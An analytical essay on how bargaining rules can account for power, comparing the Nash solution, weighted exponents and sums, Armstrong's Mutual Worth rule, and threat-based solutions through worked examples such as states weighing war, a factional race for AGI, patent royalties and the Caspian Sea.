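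A ruler's general appetite for war cannot explain why mismatched ethnic groups fought more often than others, because Morelli and colleagues compared groups in the same country and year, which all faced the same government. But a ruler may gain more from fighting one group than another, and rebel leaders have their own ambitions. The study of neighbouring states controls for democracy in one set of estimates, and the association with mismatch remains strong. However, democracy is only a rough guide to a leader's bias, and neither study measures what leaders personally stood to gain or lose.

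The two explanations are compatible, since a biased leader may start a war over a gap that an unbiased one would tolerate. Telling them apart would require data on leaders' personal stakes, especially in cases where shares already matched power. If wars in those cases were more common under leaders who stood to gain personally, that would be evidence that bias is a separate cause.

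## How can power be built into a bargain?

A bargaining rule can include power in three places: the disagreement point, the exponents of a Nash product, or the weights in a sum of utilities. The same estimate of power leads to different plans depending on where the rule uses it. If one side has an 80 percent chance of winning a fight, using that figure in the wrong place can give either side a reason to start one.

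### Power in the disagreement point

The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay on compromise bases each party's fallback on its chance of winning. In its main example, deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals, even if that means eliminating most wild habitats. The two factions are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values on the future. Each faction's utility is 100 if it wins and 0 if it loses, so a faction with probability *p* of winning has an expected utility of 100*p* from the race.

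With even odds of winning the race, each faction expects a value of 50. They could instead agree to remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care least about, such as insects. The essay supposes both sides would value this plan at 60. Racing uses no resources and does no damage in this model, so the gain comes entirely from the factions' different priorities. In Fearon's model, the gain comes from avoiding the destruction and expense of war. If the factions' aims were completely opposed and neither minded risk, a compromise could at best match what both already expected.

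Now suppose the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning. Let *x* be the welfarists' utility and *y* the ecologists'. The essay uses this Pareto frontier as an illustration:

y = 100 − x²/100

The fallbacks are 20 for the welfarists and 80 for the ecologists, so the symmetric Nash solution maximises

(x − 20) × (y − 80) = (x − 20) × (20 − x²/100)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 3x² − 40x − 2000 = 0. The positive solution is x = 33.3, which leaves the ecologists with 88.9. The essay's table uses steps of 2, so its best point is about 34 and 88. If the rule had used fallbacks of zero for both factions, the ecologists would have got only 66.7 and would have done better by racing.

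The Center on Long-Term Risk says compromises are necessarily weighted by power. Power does set the limits of a compromise, since neither faction will accept less than it expects from the race. But any efficient plan that gives the welfarists between 20 and 44.7 is better for both factions than racing, so the best acceptable plan for the welfarists, the weaker side, gives them more than twice as much as the worst.

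The essay suggests that a faction's odds depend roughly on its financial, political, cultural and technological resources and its potential for growth, and that a small movement that expects to grow should therefore not settle early for minor concessions. It compares this to a start-up deciding whether to sell. But waiting can go badly. Groupon turned down Google's $5.75 billion offer in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

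### Power in the exponents

In the weighted Nash solution, the exponents set how the parties share the gains from agreement. If two parties with fallbacks *a₀* and *b₀* divide a prize worth 1 and value each unit equally, A's share is

a₀ + α × (1 − a₀ − b₀)

where α is A's exponent and 1 − α is B's.

Kalai (1977) showed in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* that only the weighted Nash solutions meet Pareto optimality, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives, which are Nash's conditions without symmetry. Treutlein notes that the result still holds if Pareto optimality is replaced by a requirement that every party gain something from the deal.

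These conditions don't determine the exponents, but a single case does. If two parties with fallbacks of zero would split one unit 70 to 30, their exponents must be 0.7 and 0.3, and the formula then gives the outcome of every other bargain between them.

An exponent can represent different things in different models of the bargaining process. In the best-known model, by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two parties take turns making offers, and both prefer earlier payoffs. The party making an offer needs to give the other only as much as waiting would be worth to it, so an impatient party will accept less. As the time between offers shrinks, the outcome approaches a weighted Nash solution in which A's exponent is B's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. If A discounts the future by 5 percent a year and B by 15 percent, A's exponent is 0.75.

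Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, review this and other models. In some models with several parties, each proposer is chosen at random, and a party's exponent is its probability of being chosen. In Anbarci and Sun's own game, player 1 proposes a plan, and player 2 responds with a counteroffer and a probability that the talks will continue. If they continue, player 1 chooses between the counteroffer and a version of the original proposal, which is scaled down more when the probability of continuing is lower. To halve the proposal, player 2 must accept a 7 in 8 chance that the talks collapse if player 1's exponent is 0.75, but only about a 1 in 5 chance if it is 0.25.

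None of these quantities measures fighting strength. A state with a weak army may be more patient than one with a strong army. Even in economics, models don't always tie exponents to their supposed causes. Anbarci and Sun point out that job-search models often justify unequal exponents by differences in patience while assuming, for simplicity, that firms and workers discount the future at the same rate.

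Some writers call the exponent a party's power, even when the parties are goals within one person. Suppose the goal of saving the world has two thirds of a person's power and the goal of playing video games has one third. If the two goals bargain over the person's time from fallbacks of zero, the weighted Nash solution gives two thirds of the time to saving the world and one third to video games. Power here is an assumption about how much each goal should count, and the model does not explain where it comes from.

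Exponents can nevertheless deter war if each side's exponent equals its chance of winning and its fallback equals what it would get by losing. This follows from a condition that Anbarci and Sun use to characterise the weighted Nash solution. Under this condition, a party with exponent α must get at least as much from the bargain as it would expect from a lottery in which it has probability α of choosing its favourite plan and otherwise gets its fallback. A winner-take-all war is a lottery of this kind, except that fighting also leaves both sides worse off, so neither side expects to gain by starting one.

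With fallbacks of zero and exponents of 0.2 and 0.8, the animal welfarists get 33.3 and the deep ecologists 88.9, the same as when the odds were in the fallbacks. This match is a coincidence, since at even odds the welfarists get 57.7 if the odds are in the exponents and 60.8 if they are in the fallbacks. But both methods always give each faction at least what it expects from the race. For a single divisible prize, putting the odds in the exponents gives each side a share equal to its chance of winning.

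### Counting power twice

A designer who puts the odds in the fallbacks and the exponents counts the same advantage twice. Consider again the two states that expect 0.7 and 0.1 from war. The symmetric Nash solution gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. If the rule also gives A an exponent of 0.8, because that is A's chance of winning, A gets

0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.86

and B gets 0.14. Both divisions prevent war. So would any other pair of positive exponents, because each side would still get its war payoff plus some of the surplus. Once the disagreement point is war, deterrence does not require unequal exponents.

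The extra exponents can even make peace less secure. B gains 0.1 over its war payoff under the first division but only 0.04 under the second. If B's true war payoff were 0.15 instead of 0.1, it would still accept the first division but would go to war rather than accept the second.

This kind of double counting appears in a real proposal for patent cases. When an American court sets a royalty for a patent that a company has infringed, it can consider what the two sides would have agreed in a hypothetical negotiation. Kryskowski and Kryskowski (2020), in *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty*, suggest ways of choosing the exponents for that negotiation. In one version, both sides take each party's bargaining strength to be its fallback, which makes the patent owner's exponent

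½ + (a₀ − b₀)/2

With fallbacks of 0.7 and 0.1, the exponent is 0.8 and the owner's share of the profit is 0.86. Kryskowski and Kryskowski note that this method penalises a weak fallback much more than the symmetric solution does.

They also suggest measures of strength that do not use the fallbacks directly, such as the number of firms that might want a licence. But a patent owner with many potential customers can sell to someone else if the talks fail, so its fallback may already include that advantage, even though the formula treats the two measures as separate.

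The same problem can arise when the parties are moral theories. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) consider a person who is unsure which theory is true and lets the theories bargain over what to do. Each theory's exponent is the person's credence in it, meaning how probable the person thinks it is. Nobody can observe what would happen if the theories failed to agree, so they consider several disagreement points. One is a lottery that picks each theory's favourite act with a probability equal to the person's credence in that theory. With this disagreement point, credence would affect both the fallbacks and the exponents.

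### When exponents might be needed

Exponents have a clearer purpose when they represent an advantage that the fallbacks leave out. If A is four times as patient as B, A could perhaps get 0.86 by haggling, even though war is worth only 0.7 to it. A would then reject an arbitrator's offer of 0.8, but it would go back to haggling rather than go to war. The higher exponent would therefore help keep A in arbitration, not prevent an attack.

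An unequal split of the surplus can also protect against a mistaken estimate. If A has a weapon that B does not know about and so expects 0.82 from war, it will fight rather than accept a share of 0.8, but it will accept 0.86. A larger margin for A leaves a smaller one for B, so whether the unequal split makes peace more likely depends on which side's war payoff the rule is more likely to have underestimated.

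Exponents may also be useful when the disagreement point is a peaceful status quo that reflects little of the parties' strength. Researchers have applied them this way to the Caspian Sea, whose oil, gas and waters have been disputed since the Soviet Union broke up. They set the fallback of each of the five coastal states (Azerbaijan, Iran, Kazakhstan, Russia and Turkmenistan) at the resources within ten nautical miles of its shore, based on a 1940 treaty between Iran and the Soviet Union. These strips contain so little of the total value that rules without power weights gave every state close to 20 percent.

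The researchers then added weights for power from outside the bargain. They took their estimates of this power, which were based on socio-economic and political criteria, from earlier work, including *A Descriptive Model to Analyze Asymmetric Multilateral Negotiations* (Sheikhmohammady and Madani, 2008). With these weights, the shares ranged from 12 to 36 percent under the Nash solution and two other rules. Russia got the largest share despite having one of the smallest fallbacks by resource value, and Turkmenistan got the smallest share despite having one of the largest fallbacks.

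When the fallbacks are this small, a state's share under the weighted Nash solution almost equals its exponent, so the result mostly restates the estimate of each state's power. It does not show that Russia would fight if it got less than 36 percent, because that would depend on what Russia could expect from a conflict.

Power can also bring benefits, such as military control, that a model dividing only territory and resources would miss. In 2018 the five states bordering the Caspian Sea agreed a convention that bars other countries' military vessels from the sea but leaves some maritime borders unsettled. The World Economic Forum's *What the new Caspian Sea deal means for military balance in the region* (2018) says the convention in effect cedes control of the Caspian to Moscow. Russia had opposed an alternative based on national coastlines, which would have limited its military presence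 to the northwest.

### Power in the weights of a sum

The third method multiplies each party's utility by a measure of its power and adds the results. The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates a version of this with two imaginary agents, one that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that wants as many staples as possible. It represents their values by the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the paperclip maker has twice as much power, its vector counts double and the sum is (2, 1). The Center takes this to mean that two thirds of the resources should go to paperclips and one third to staples.

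The same numbers give a different answer if they are weights in a sum to be maximised. If each agent's utility equals the resources it gets, the best plan makes only paperclips. If utility is the square root of those resources, the best plan gives the paperclip maker four fifths of them, and a 2 to 1 division would need weights in a ratio of about 1.41 to 1. An agent's weight is therefore not its share of the resources, and a ratio of power does not translate directly into a ratio of weights.

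The essay also explains why a 2 to 1 division can be wrong even when the power ratio is correct. Suppose someone invents a staple that can hold paperclips, while no paperclip can hold staples. The staple maker can now offer to include paperclips in return for more than a third of the resources, even though it is no more likely to win a fight.

Suppose that every unit of staples can hold half a unit of paperclips without using extra resources. The fallbacks are still two thirds for the paperclip maker and one third for the staple maker, since a victorious staple maker would not make any paperclips. Under the symmetric Nash solution, half of the resources now go to staples. The staple maker's utility rises from one third to one half, and the paperclip maker's from two thirds to three quarters.

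Using the odds as weights can even give the weaker party a reason to race. In the 80-20 case, maximising 0.2*x* + 0.8*y* gives the animal welfarists 12.5, less than the 20 they expect from the race. The weights that reproduce the symmetric Nash solution are 0.4 and 0.6, much closer to equal than the odds.

| Rule in the 80-20 case | Animal welfarists | Deep ecologists | Who would rather race? |
|---|---|---|---|
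| Nash product, fallbacks of 0 | 57.7 | 66.7 | Deep ecologists |
| Sum with equal weights | 50 | 75 | Deep ecologists |
| Nash product, fallbacks of 20 and 80 | 33.3 | 88.9 | Neither |
| Nash product, fallbacks of 0, exponents of 0.2 and 0.8 | 33.3 | 88.9 | Neither |
| Nash product, fallbacks of 20 and 80, exponents of 0.2 and 0.8 | 26.2 | 93.1 | Neither |
| Sum with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 | 12.5 | 98.4 | Animal welfarists |

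In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) looks for weights that would make a compromise attractive to all agents in distant parts of the universe who cannot communicate but reason in similar ways. Oesterheld argues that they should all maximise the same weighted sum of utilities instead of each favouring its own values. Suppose each of two agents can either keep 10 units of utility or give the other 11. If each multiplies its own utility by 1.2, it values keeping at 12 and giving at 11, so both keep and get 10 instead of 11. Any extra weight for a powerful agent would therefore have to be part of the sum that all the agents maximise.

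Oesterheld rejects equal weights on utilities scaled from 0 to 1, partly because a millionaire would have to spend half of her resources on a beggar's wishes, which is the same problem as in Armstrong's story of the slug and the republic. Oesterheld also gives a case in which the agents have equal resources. One agent cares almost entirely about an outcome that is rarely possible, and the other divides all outcomes into good and bad. Most decisions can change the second agent's utility a lot and the first agent's hardly at all, so the joint plan nearly always serves the second agent. Adjusting the weights for resources alone would not solve this problem.

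Oesterheld proposes testing a compromise by whether every agent expects the same gain from it. But some values may have more adherents or resources behind them, so Oesterheld suggests that gains should probably be proportional to the resources each value system contributes. The Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution to the groups it could join, might serve as a model. Oesterheld does not settle on a formula or on the baseline for measuring gains.

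A weighted sum of utilities may have no suitable weights. Suppose three agents share strawberry and vanilla cake, and each one's utility rises at a constant rate with the amount of each flavour it gets. Maximising a weighted sum gives all of each flavour to the agent with the highest weighted value for it, so unless there is a tie, at least one agent gets nothing. Maximising a Nash product avoids this because the product is zero if any agent gains nothing.

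It also matters when the parties choose the weights. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a machine will let each of two agents either take some cake or send the other 20 percent more. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 the reverse. Before they know which flavour the machine makes, both gain from agreeing to equal weights. If each flavour is equally likely and keeping the cake means getting one unit, each agent expects a utility of 2.2 with the agreement and 1.5 without it. But if the machine turns out to make vanilla, the agreement gives all the cake to agent 2, and agent 1 would do better by keeping its own unit. Unless the parties are committed, weights that everyone accepted at the start can give somebody a reason to defect later. Oesterheld thinks the agents should commit themselves in advance.

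### Who counts as one party

All three methods assume that somebody has decided who the parties are. In Treutlein's case of two players with a shared goal and a third with a different one, the shared goal gets half of the unit they divide under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution but two thirds under the Nash solution, which maximises

g² × (1 − g)

where *g* is the amount that goes to the shared goal. The square appears because both players gain *g*. With fallbacks of 2, 2 and 1, the payoffs are about 2.67, 2.67 and 1.33. (Treutlein prints 2.3 for the third player, which looks like a slip, since that player would then gain more than the whole surplus.)

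Treutlein prefers the Nash result because two players should count for more than one. That is reasonable if they are separate people with their own claims, but less so if one organisation has split itself in two to get a larger share. In the case with war payoffs of 0.7 and 0.1, suppose A presents itself as two allied states that each expect 0.35 from war. The symmetric Nash solution then divides the surplus of 0.2 equally among three parties, so A's total rises from 0.8 to 0.83. Splitting affects only the surplus, so B still gets more than its war payoff, but a smaller part of the gains from peace.

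A designer can prevent this by fixing a faction's total exponent according to its power. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the exponents of identical parties add up, so a party with an exponent of 0.5 has the same effect as two copies with 0.25 each. A faction whose total is fixed therefore gains nothing by splitting. The same arithmetic explains a second result of Kalai's, that every weighted Nash solution arises from symmetric bargaining among copies of the original parties. For example, an exponent of three quarters for A corresponds to three copies of A bargaining with one copy of B.

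The exponents can therefore represent headcount or power, and the two may divide the surplus differently. The third player in Treutlein's example might have as many resources as the other two together. If so, weighting the players equally gives the goal shared by the other two two thirds of the surplus, while weighting them in proportion to resources gives it half.

Splitting a party is harmless only if the parts want the same thing. In the example of the person with two wishes, suppose there are five equally likely worlds in which the person's efforts to save the world would be one, two, three, four or five times as effective. If the wish to play video games is represented by a single party that cares only about total playing time across the worlds, the weighted Nash solution has the person play all the time in the two worlds where effort achieves least, and never in the other three. If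 it is instead represented by five parties that split the same total exponent and each care about one world, the person plays in every world, from all the time in the first to a fifth of the time in the last. A state or a movement that bargains as one party can similarly trade away the interests of some members to benefit others, even if its total weight is right.

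## Can power be measured by what each party would pay to control the other?

Weighting a bargain by odds requires someone to estimate them. In *Gains from trade*, Armstrong proposed a rule called the Mutual Worth Bargaining Solution, which takes the weights from the parties' own preferences instead.

### How the rule sets the weights

In Armstrong's view, what each party really offers in a trade is influence over its decisions, so a party's power is whatever its decisions are worth to the other. The rule fixes two points on each party's utility scale. The default, Armstrong's term for the disagreement point, counts as 0. The outcome in which the party controls all of the other's decisions as well as its own counts as 1. The parties then choose the plan with the highest total:

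(a − a₀) / (a₁ − a₀) + (b − b₀) / (b₁ − b₀)

Here *a₀* and *b₀* are A's and B's utilities at the default, and *a₁* and *b₁* are what each would get with full control. A party's weight is therefore 1 divided by what it would gain from controlling the other, so a party that would gain little has a large weight.

Suppose the republic owns the equivalent of a million leaves, the slug owns one, and each values every leaf equally. Control over the slug would bring the republic one more leaf, so the republic's weight is 1. Control over the republic would bring the slug a million leaves, so the slug's weight is one millionth. One leaf for the republic then counts as much as a million for the slug. Armstrong thought we should expect this, given the difference in power.

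Armstrong called power "nebulous" and noted that parties may disagree about how much of it each has. Under this rule, each party states only how much it would value control over the other, so nobody has to count fleets. But the rule still needs a default, and Armstrong assumed that one was available. The default is clear enough if the slug and the republic sit at opposite ends of a regulated wormhole and can exchange only safe goods. If the republic could invade, the default would depend on how an invasion would go, which somebody would have to estimate.

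The race between deep ecologists and animal welfarists shows how the rule works when the default is a contest. The ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning, so they expect 80 from the race and would gain 20 from full control. The welfarists expect 20 and would gain 80. The weights are therefore 4 to 1 in the ecologists' favor, the same as the odds. This happens in any costless race that gives the winner 100 and the loser 0, because each side's gain from control is 100 times the other's chance of winning. Mutual Worth then amounts to the sum weighted by the odds, and the welfarists would rather race than accept its result.

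Armstrong objected that the Nash solution doesn't account for relative power and would be the same even if one player controlled nothing. The formula does ignore who controls what, but the default reflects who controls what. If the slug has nothing the republic wants, no plan can improve on the republic's default, and the republic loses nothing under the Nash solution.

Armstrong also equated the two points of full control with the ideal points in the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. But those ideal points leave the other party at least its fallback. Using them would give the two states with war payoffs of 0.7 and 0.1 equal weights, because each could gain at most 0.2.

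### Small leads and modest wishes

Wei Dai, commenting on the post, noticed that a party with slightly more resources can get everything. Another commenter gave an example in which Alice has $1,000, Bob has $1,100, each values every dollar equally, and they can only give each other money. Alice would gain $1,100 by controlling Bob, and Bob would gain $1,000 by controlling Alice. A dollar therefore adds 1/1,100 to the total if Alice has it and 1/1,000 if Bob does, so the rule gives Bob all $2,100. If Alice had started with $101 more, the rule would have given her everything.

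Armstrong replied that any sum of utilities behaves this way on a straight frontier, and that real frontiers have few long straight stretches because extra resources usually add less and less utility. Even the poorer party can end up with everything. Suppose Alice, who is poorer, has utility 1 with all the money, 0 with her own $1,000 and −1 with nothing. Bob has utility 1 with all the money, 0 with his own money and −0.5 with nothing, and both utilities follow straight lines between these points. Giving everything to Alice produces a total utility of 0.5, while giving everything to Bob produces 0, so Alice gets all the money.

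That reply shows that the rule doesn't always favour the strong, but it also casts doubt on whether the rule measures strength. In another of Wei Dai's examples, Alice and Bob each own one unit of a resource. Alice values every unit equally. Bob values anything beyond his first unit only a ninth as much, and anything beyond 1.9 units not at all. Control over Alice would add just 0.1 to Bob's utility, while control over Bob would add 1 to Alice's, so the rule counts Bob's utility ten times as much as hers and gives him 1.9 units, leaving her with 0.1.

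Armstrong confirmed the result and attributed it to Bob's low ideal point. A party's ideal point can be low because the other party has little to give, or because the party is already nearly satisfied. Only the first reason is related to power, but the formula treats both the same way.

The rule can also lead a party to refuse an offer that would make both parties richer. Suppose Alice has $1,100 and Carol has $1,000, and before they bargain somebody offers to give Alice $10 and Carol $210 if Alice agrees. If Alice accepts, Carol will have more money than she does, and the rule will give Carol everything. Alice does better to refuse and take Carol's $1,000. The commenter who described this problem suggested fixing the default at a date before the offer, since Alice's answer is itself a decision that Carol would pay to control. That removes Alice's reason to refuse, but a party that grew much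 stronger after the chosen date might then do better by walking away.

### When the weaker party would rather fight

If control means getting the whole prize, A would gain 0.3 over its war payoff and B would gain 0.9, so the rule gives A's utility three times the weight of B's. Because the frontier is straight, A then gets everything. B gets nothing, which is less than the 0.1 it expects from war, so the weights meant to keep A from defecting give B a reason to defect.

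Diminishing returns do not necessarily help the slug. If utility is the square root of the number of leaves, the slug keeps about one four-millionth of its only leaf. One commenter pointed out that a slug facing a republic with diminishing returns could hope to keep its leaf only if losing it would hurt the slug more than gaining a galaxy of leaves would benefit it. Armstrong stressed that nobody can lose more utility than they could have gained at best. This limits the republic's loss to the value of one leaf, but it barely protects the slug, which could have gained a galaxy of leaves.

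Treutlein rejects the rule as a model of compromise partly because it doesn't guarantee every participant a gain. The rule also doesn't solve the problem of groups that would do better by leaving a larger agreement.

Armstrong knew that a party could lose but expected this to be rare. Neither party can score above 1, so if any available plan has a total above 1, the chosen plan must benefit both. Plans with a total above 1 occupy a quarter of the region in which solutions can lie, so if the available plans were scattered over that region at random, the chosen plan would probably benefit both parties.

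One commenter doubted that plans are scattered in this way, because they become rarer the more they offer both sides. Another observed that strangers who pass in the street usually have nothing to trade, though each would gain from having the other's wallet. Armstrong answered that the strangers belong to the same economy and the rule should cover all their future dealings, which could produce large gains. The answer is reasonable for people in a market, but it helps less with two states dividing a fixed prize, where the only gain is avoiding the losses of a war.

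### Not knowing whom one will meet

Armstrong's other defence was that parties should accept some losses in return for larger gains elsewhere. Suppose the best plan scores 0.5 for one party and −0.25 for the other. A party that is equally likely to be on either side expects 0.125, which is better than the 0 it would get by insisting on no losses.

The same reasoning favours Mutual Worth over the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives both parties the same score, *h*, when used with Armstrong's ideal points. Mutual Worth gives them scores *x* and *y* with the highest possible total, so *x* + *y* is at least 2*h*. A party with an equal chance of being on either side therefore expects (*x* + *y*)/2, which is at least *h*.

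But the scores are in different units. When Bob takes Alice's $1,000, he scores 1 and she scores −0.91. Someone equally likely to be in either position would gain nothing on average in dollars, and by assumption both parties value every dollar equally. Yet that person's expected score would be about 0.045, an apparent gain that arises because a dollar counts for more on the richer party's scale. A commenter made this objection in general terms, and another compared the argument to the two-envelopes paradox, a puzzle in which someone seems to gain on average by swapping one sealed envelope of money for another, however often they swap.

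Armstrong replied that someone with complicated preferences could be on either side of a bargain, even against weaker partners, so the same person might win and lose on comparable scales. The commenter thought this was very unlikely to hold in general. Armstrong accepted that a rigorous version would need probabilities of meeting different partners, and that the premises of the informal proof might be false.

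A party that knows something about its likely partners may have reason to refuse the rule. Wei Dai imagined that Alice is equally likely to meet Carol, who is slightly richer than she is, or Dave, who has almost nothing. Under the rule, Alice is then equally likely to lose everything or gain very little. Armstrong agreed that Alice would prefer the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution here, and said the argument was meant for people who know nothing about whom they will meet. States negotiating over a possible war seldom know so little about each other.

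A formal result supports part of Armstrong's case. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, studied a rule that rescales everyone's utility to run from zero to one and maximises the sum. Among rules that don't depend on the units in which utility is measured, this one gives each person the highest expected utility over a certain class of random sequences of future bargains. But the result covers only that class, so a party that expects to be the weaker one most of the time can't rely on it.

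Treutlein adds that the Nash solution can also account for uncertainty about future partners. The parties can bargain over what they expect to get across all the situations they might face, and the Nash solution then selects a plan that is efficient by their own beliefs. Maximising a sum is not a special advantage either, since the Nash solution also maximises some weighted sum.

### Allowing only improvements

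In the discussion, Armstrong offered a version that considers only plans better than the default for both parties. If the weights stay the same, the chosen plan favours the stronger party as much as this condition allows.

| Rule, with war payoffs of 0.7 and 0.1 | A's share | B's share | Who would rather fight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Symmetric Nash solution | 0.8 | 0.2 | Neither |
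| Mutual Worth | 1 | 0 | B |
| Mutual Worth, improvements only | just under 0.9 | just over 0.1 | Neither |

The repair prevents war if the estimates are exact, but it gives B almost no gain from keeping the peace, so B would fight if its true war payoff were 0.12. In the race between the factions, the welfarists would likewise get barely more than 20, while the ecologists would get almost 96. Armstrong preferred the original version for parties who know nothing about their future partners, arguing that those who rule out losses also give up some large gains. That preference depends on the same disputed argument about averages.

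### Changing or misreporting preferences

Because a low ideal point raises a party's weight, a party can gain by wanting less of what the other has, or by pretending to. One commenter expected parties under the rule to change their own preferences to attract transfers and to look for partners who would have to pay them.

Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, showed that lying is a serious problem for the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions too. Under those two solutions, a plan is admissible if both parties prefer it to the default, while under Mutual Worth it only needs a higher total than the default. A liar who knows everyone's preferences can obtain any admissible plan by claiming to dislike all the others so much that they stop being admissible.

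Suppose three plans would give A and B gains of 8 and 1, 5 and 5, or 1 and 8. The Nash solution selects the middle one. If B claims that the first two would be far worse for it than no deal, only the third remains, and A accepts it because it is better than no deal. Under the other two rules, B must also keep its ideal point where it was, which it can do by claiming to strongly favor some plan that A hates. If both parties lie like this, they usually end up at the default.

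The victim can lose more under Mutual Worth, because an admissible plan may leave it below its fallback. In the earlier example, Alice has $1,000 and Bob has $1,100. Alice could claim that having at least $1,999.99 is worth 1 to her, that any smaller gain is worth 0, and that falling below $1,000 is worth −100. If Bob honestly reports that he values every dollar equally, losing $999.99 scores just above −1 for him. The total is slightly positive, so the rule takes $999.99 from Bob and gives it to Alice. Armstrong used these numbers as an example of genuine preferences that would favour the poorer party, and Bob could not tell whether Alice's preferences were genuine.

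Armstrong noted that such lies require knowledge of the other side's preferences, and left open how much damage small or poorly informed lies could do. In *Lying in negotiations* (2014), Armstrong extended the result to rules that need not select efficient plans. Even when the default is objective and the liar cannot change it, the liar can still choose among the plans that the default makes admissible. Mutual Worth therefore avoids an outside estimate of power only by relying on statements that each party has a reason to distort.

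### Later versions

Armstrong returned to the rule in *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019), which treats several ways of scaling utility as measures of how much utility a party would give up to move from one outcome to another. For Mutual Worth, the move is from the default to controlling every decision. The amount a party would give up for that control is set to 1 on its scale, so the party that would give up more has the smaller weight. When a reader asked what paying utility means, another reader explained it as accepting a loss outside the bargain to get a better result within it.

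Most of the other methods differ in where the move starts or ends. One starts from control by a nemesis, an agent that wants the party to do as badly as possible, and another from a random choice. In the race, each faction would pay 100 to move from its nemesis's control to its own, so the weights would be equal. If the move started from the default instead, the welfarists would pay 80 and the ecologists 20. The odds of winning affect the weights only because Mutual Worth starts from the default. The Nash solution does not fit this scheme. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution uses a similar scale but chooses the plan differently.

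In 2013, Armstrong had already looked for a way to do without a default, in the post *Mutual Worth without default point (but with potential threats)*. One idea in *Gains from trade* was to set a party's zero at what would happen if an agent with the opposite aims, or a randomly selected one, made the other party's decisions. With an opposed agent, the republic's zero would reflect the worst the slug could do to it, and the slug's zero the worst the republic could do with all its fleets. A party's weight would then fall as the other's ability to harm it grew, even if neither intended any harm.

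## Should the power to hurt others count?

A party can be powerful because it would do well alone or because it can make others do badly. The two often go together, but a bargaining rule can reward one without the other. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, describes Alice and Bob, who each own $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500 to press.

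Suppose they could also earn $4,000 by working together, and a rule splits whatever an agreement adds equally between them. Without the button, each ends up with $12,000. If Alice could earn $2,000 alone instead of working with Bob, her fallback would be $12,000, so she would get $13,000 and Bob $11,000. But the button earns her nothing by itself, and it changes the bargain only if the rule uses the result of pressing it as the fallback. The fallback is then $9,500 for Alice and nothing for Bob. An agreement adds $14,500, so Alice gets $16,750 and Bob gets $7,250.

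| Fallback (Alice's dollars, then Bob's) | Alice has no special power | Alice can earn $2,000 alone | Alice has the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each would do for their own good | 12,000 and 12,000 | 13,000 and 11,000 | 12,000 and 12,000 |
| What each would threaten to do | 12,000 and 12,000 | 13,000 and 11,000 | 16,750 and 7,250 |

### Nash's game of threats

Nash's 1950 solution took the fallback as given, but his *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) let the parties choose it. Each party first commits to a threat, an action it will have to take if they fail to agree. Each then learns the other's threat and demands a payoff for itself. If some plan meets both demands, the parties carry it out, and otherwise they carry out their threats.

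Nash argued that the demands would lead to the symmetric Nash solution, with the payoffs from the two threats as the disagreement point. Each party therefore chooses its threat for its effect on the final bargain. The threat point is the disagreement point at which neither party could improve its bargain by switching threats. Nash proved that a game between two parties has exactly one threat point, but Treutlein notes that a game with more parties could have several.

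Treutlein gives an example in which each player can help the other or look after itself, and player 2 can also harm player 1. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 helps | Player 2 looks after itself | Player 2 harms player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 helps | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Player 1 looks after itself | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

(Treutlein assigns the three actions to player 1, but (3, 3) is an equilibrium only if they belong to player 2.)

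If the players don't negotiate, each looks after itself and gets 3. Player 2 has no reason to harm player 1, since that would reduce its own payoff to 2. With (3, 3) as the disagreement point, the symmetric Nash solution is (4, 4).

In the threat game, however, player 2 threatens harm. Player 1's best response is to threaten to look after itself, so the threat point is (−3, 2). The relevant part of the Pareto frontier runs from (2, 5) to (4, 4), where y = 6 − x/2. The Nash solution maximises

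(x + 3) × (y − 2) = (x + 3) × (4 − x/2)

which gives x = 2.5 and y = 4.75. Treutlein reports the solution as (5.5, 2.75), but those are the gains over the threat point. Player 1 ends up with less than the 3 it would get if the players had never negotiated.

On this part of the frontier, player 2's final payoff rises by a quarter of a unit for each unit cut from player 1's fallback and falls by half a unit for each unit cut from its own. A threat by player 2 therefore raises its final payoff if carrying it out would reduce player 1's fallback by more than twice as much as player 2's. Here, the threat would reduce player 1's fallback by 6 and player 2's by 1.

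This depends on player 2 being committed to its threat. If talks broke down and player 2 were free to choose, it would act in its own interest and get 3 instead of 2. If player 1 expected this, it would reject 2.5 and get 3. A rule that rewards an empty threat can therefore cause the defection that weighting by power is supposed to prevent.

In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture on threats in diplomacy, Ellsberg (1968) points out that carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener or is irrational, so the threatener must find a way to make it plausible. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the same two parties interact repeatedly and can sign contracts. Treutlein doubts that the threat point suits people who can't credibly commit, and thinks that rational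 agents should refuse to give in to coercion.

### The CoCo value

When the parties can pay each other and value money equally, there is a simpler way to calculate a bargain based on threats. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai called it the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. It starts by splitting each party's payoff into two parts:

a = (a + b)/2 + (a − b)/2

The first part is the same for both parties, so both want it to be as large as possible. The second part is a contest in which one party's gain is the other's loss. The CoCo value gives each party half of the highest total they could produce together, plus what it would win or minus what it would lose if both played the contest as well as possible.

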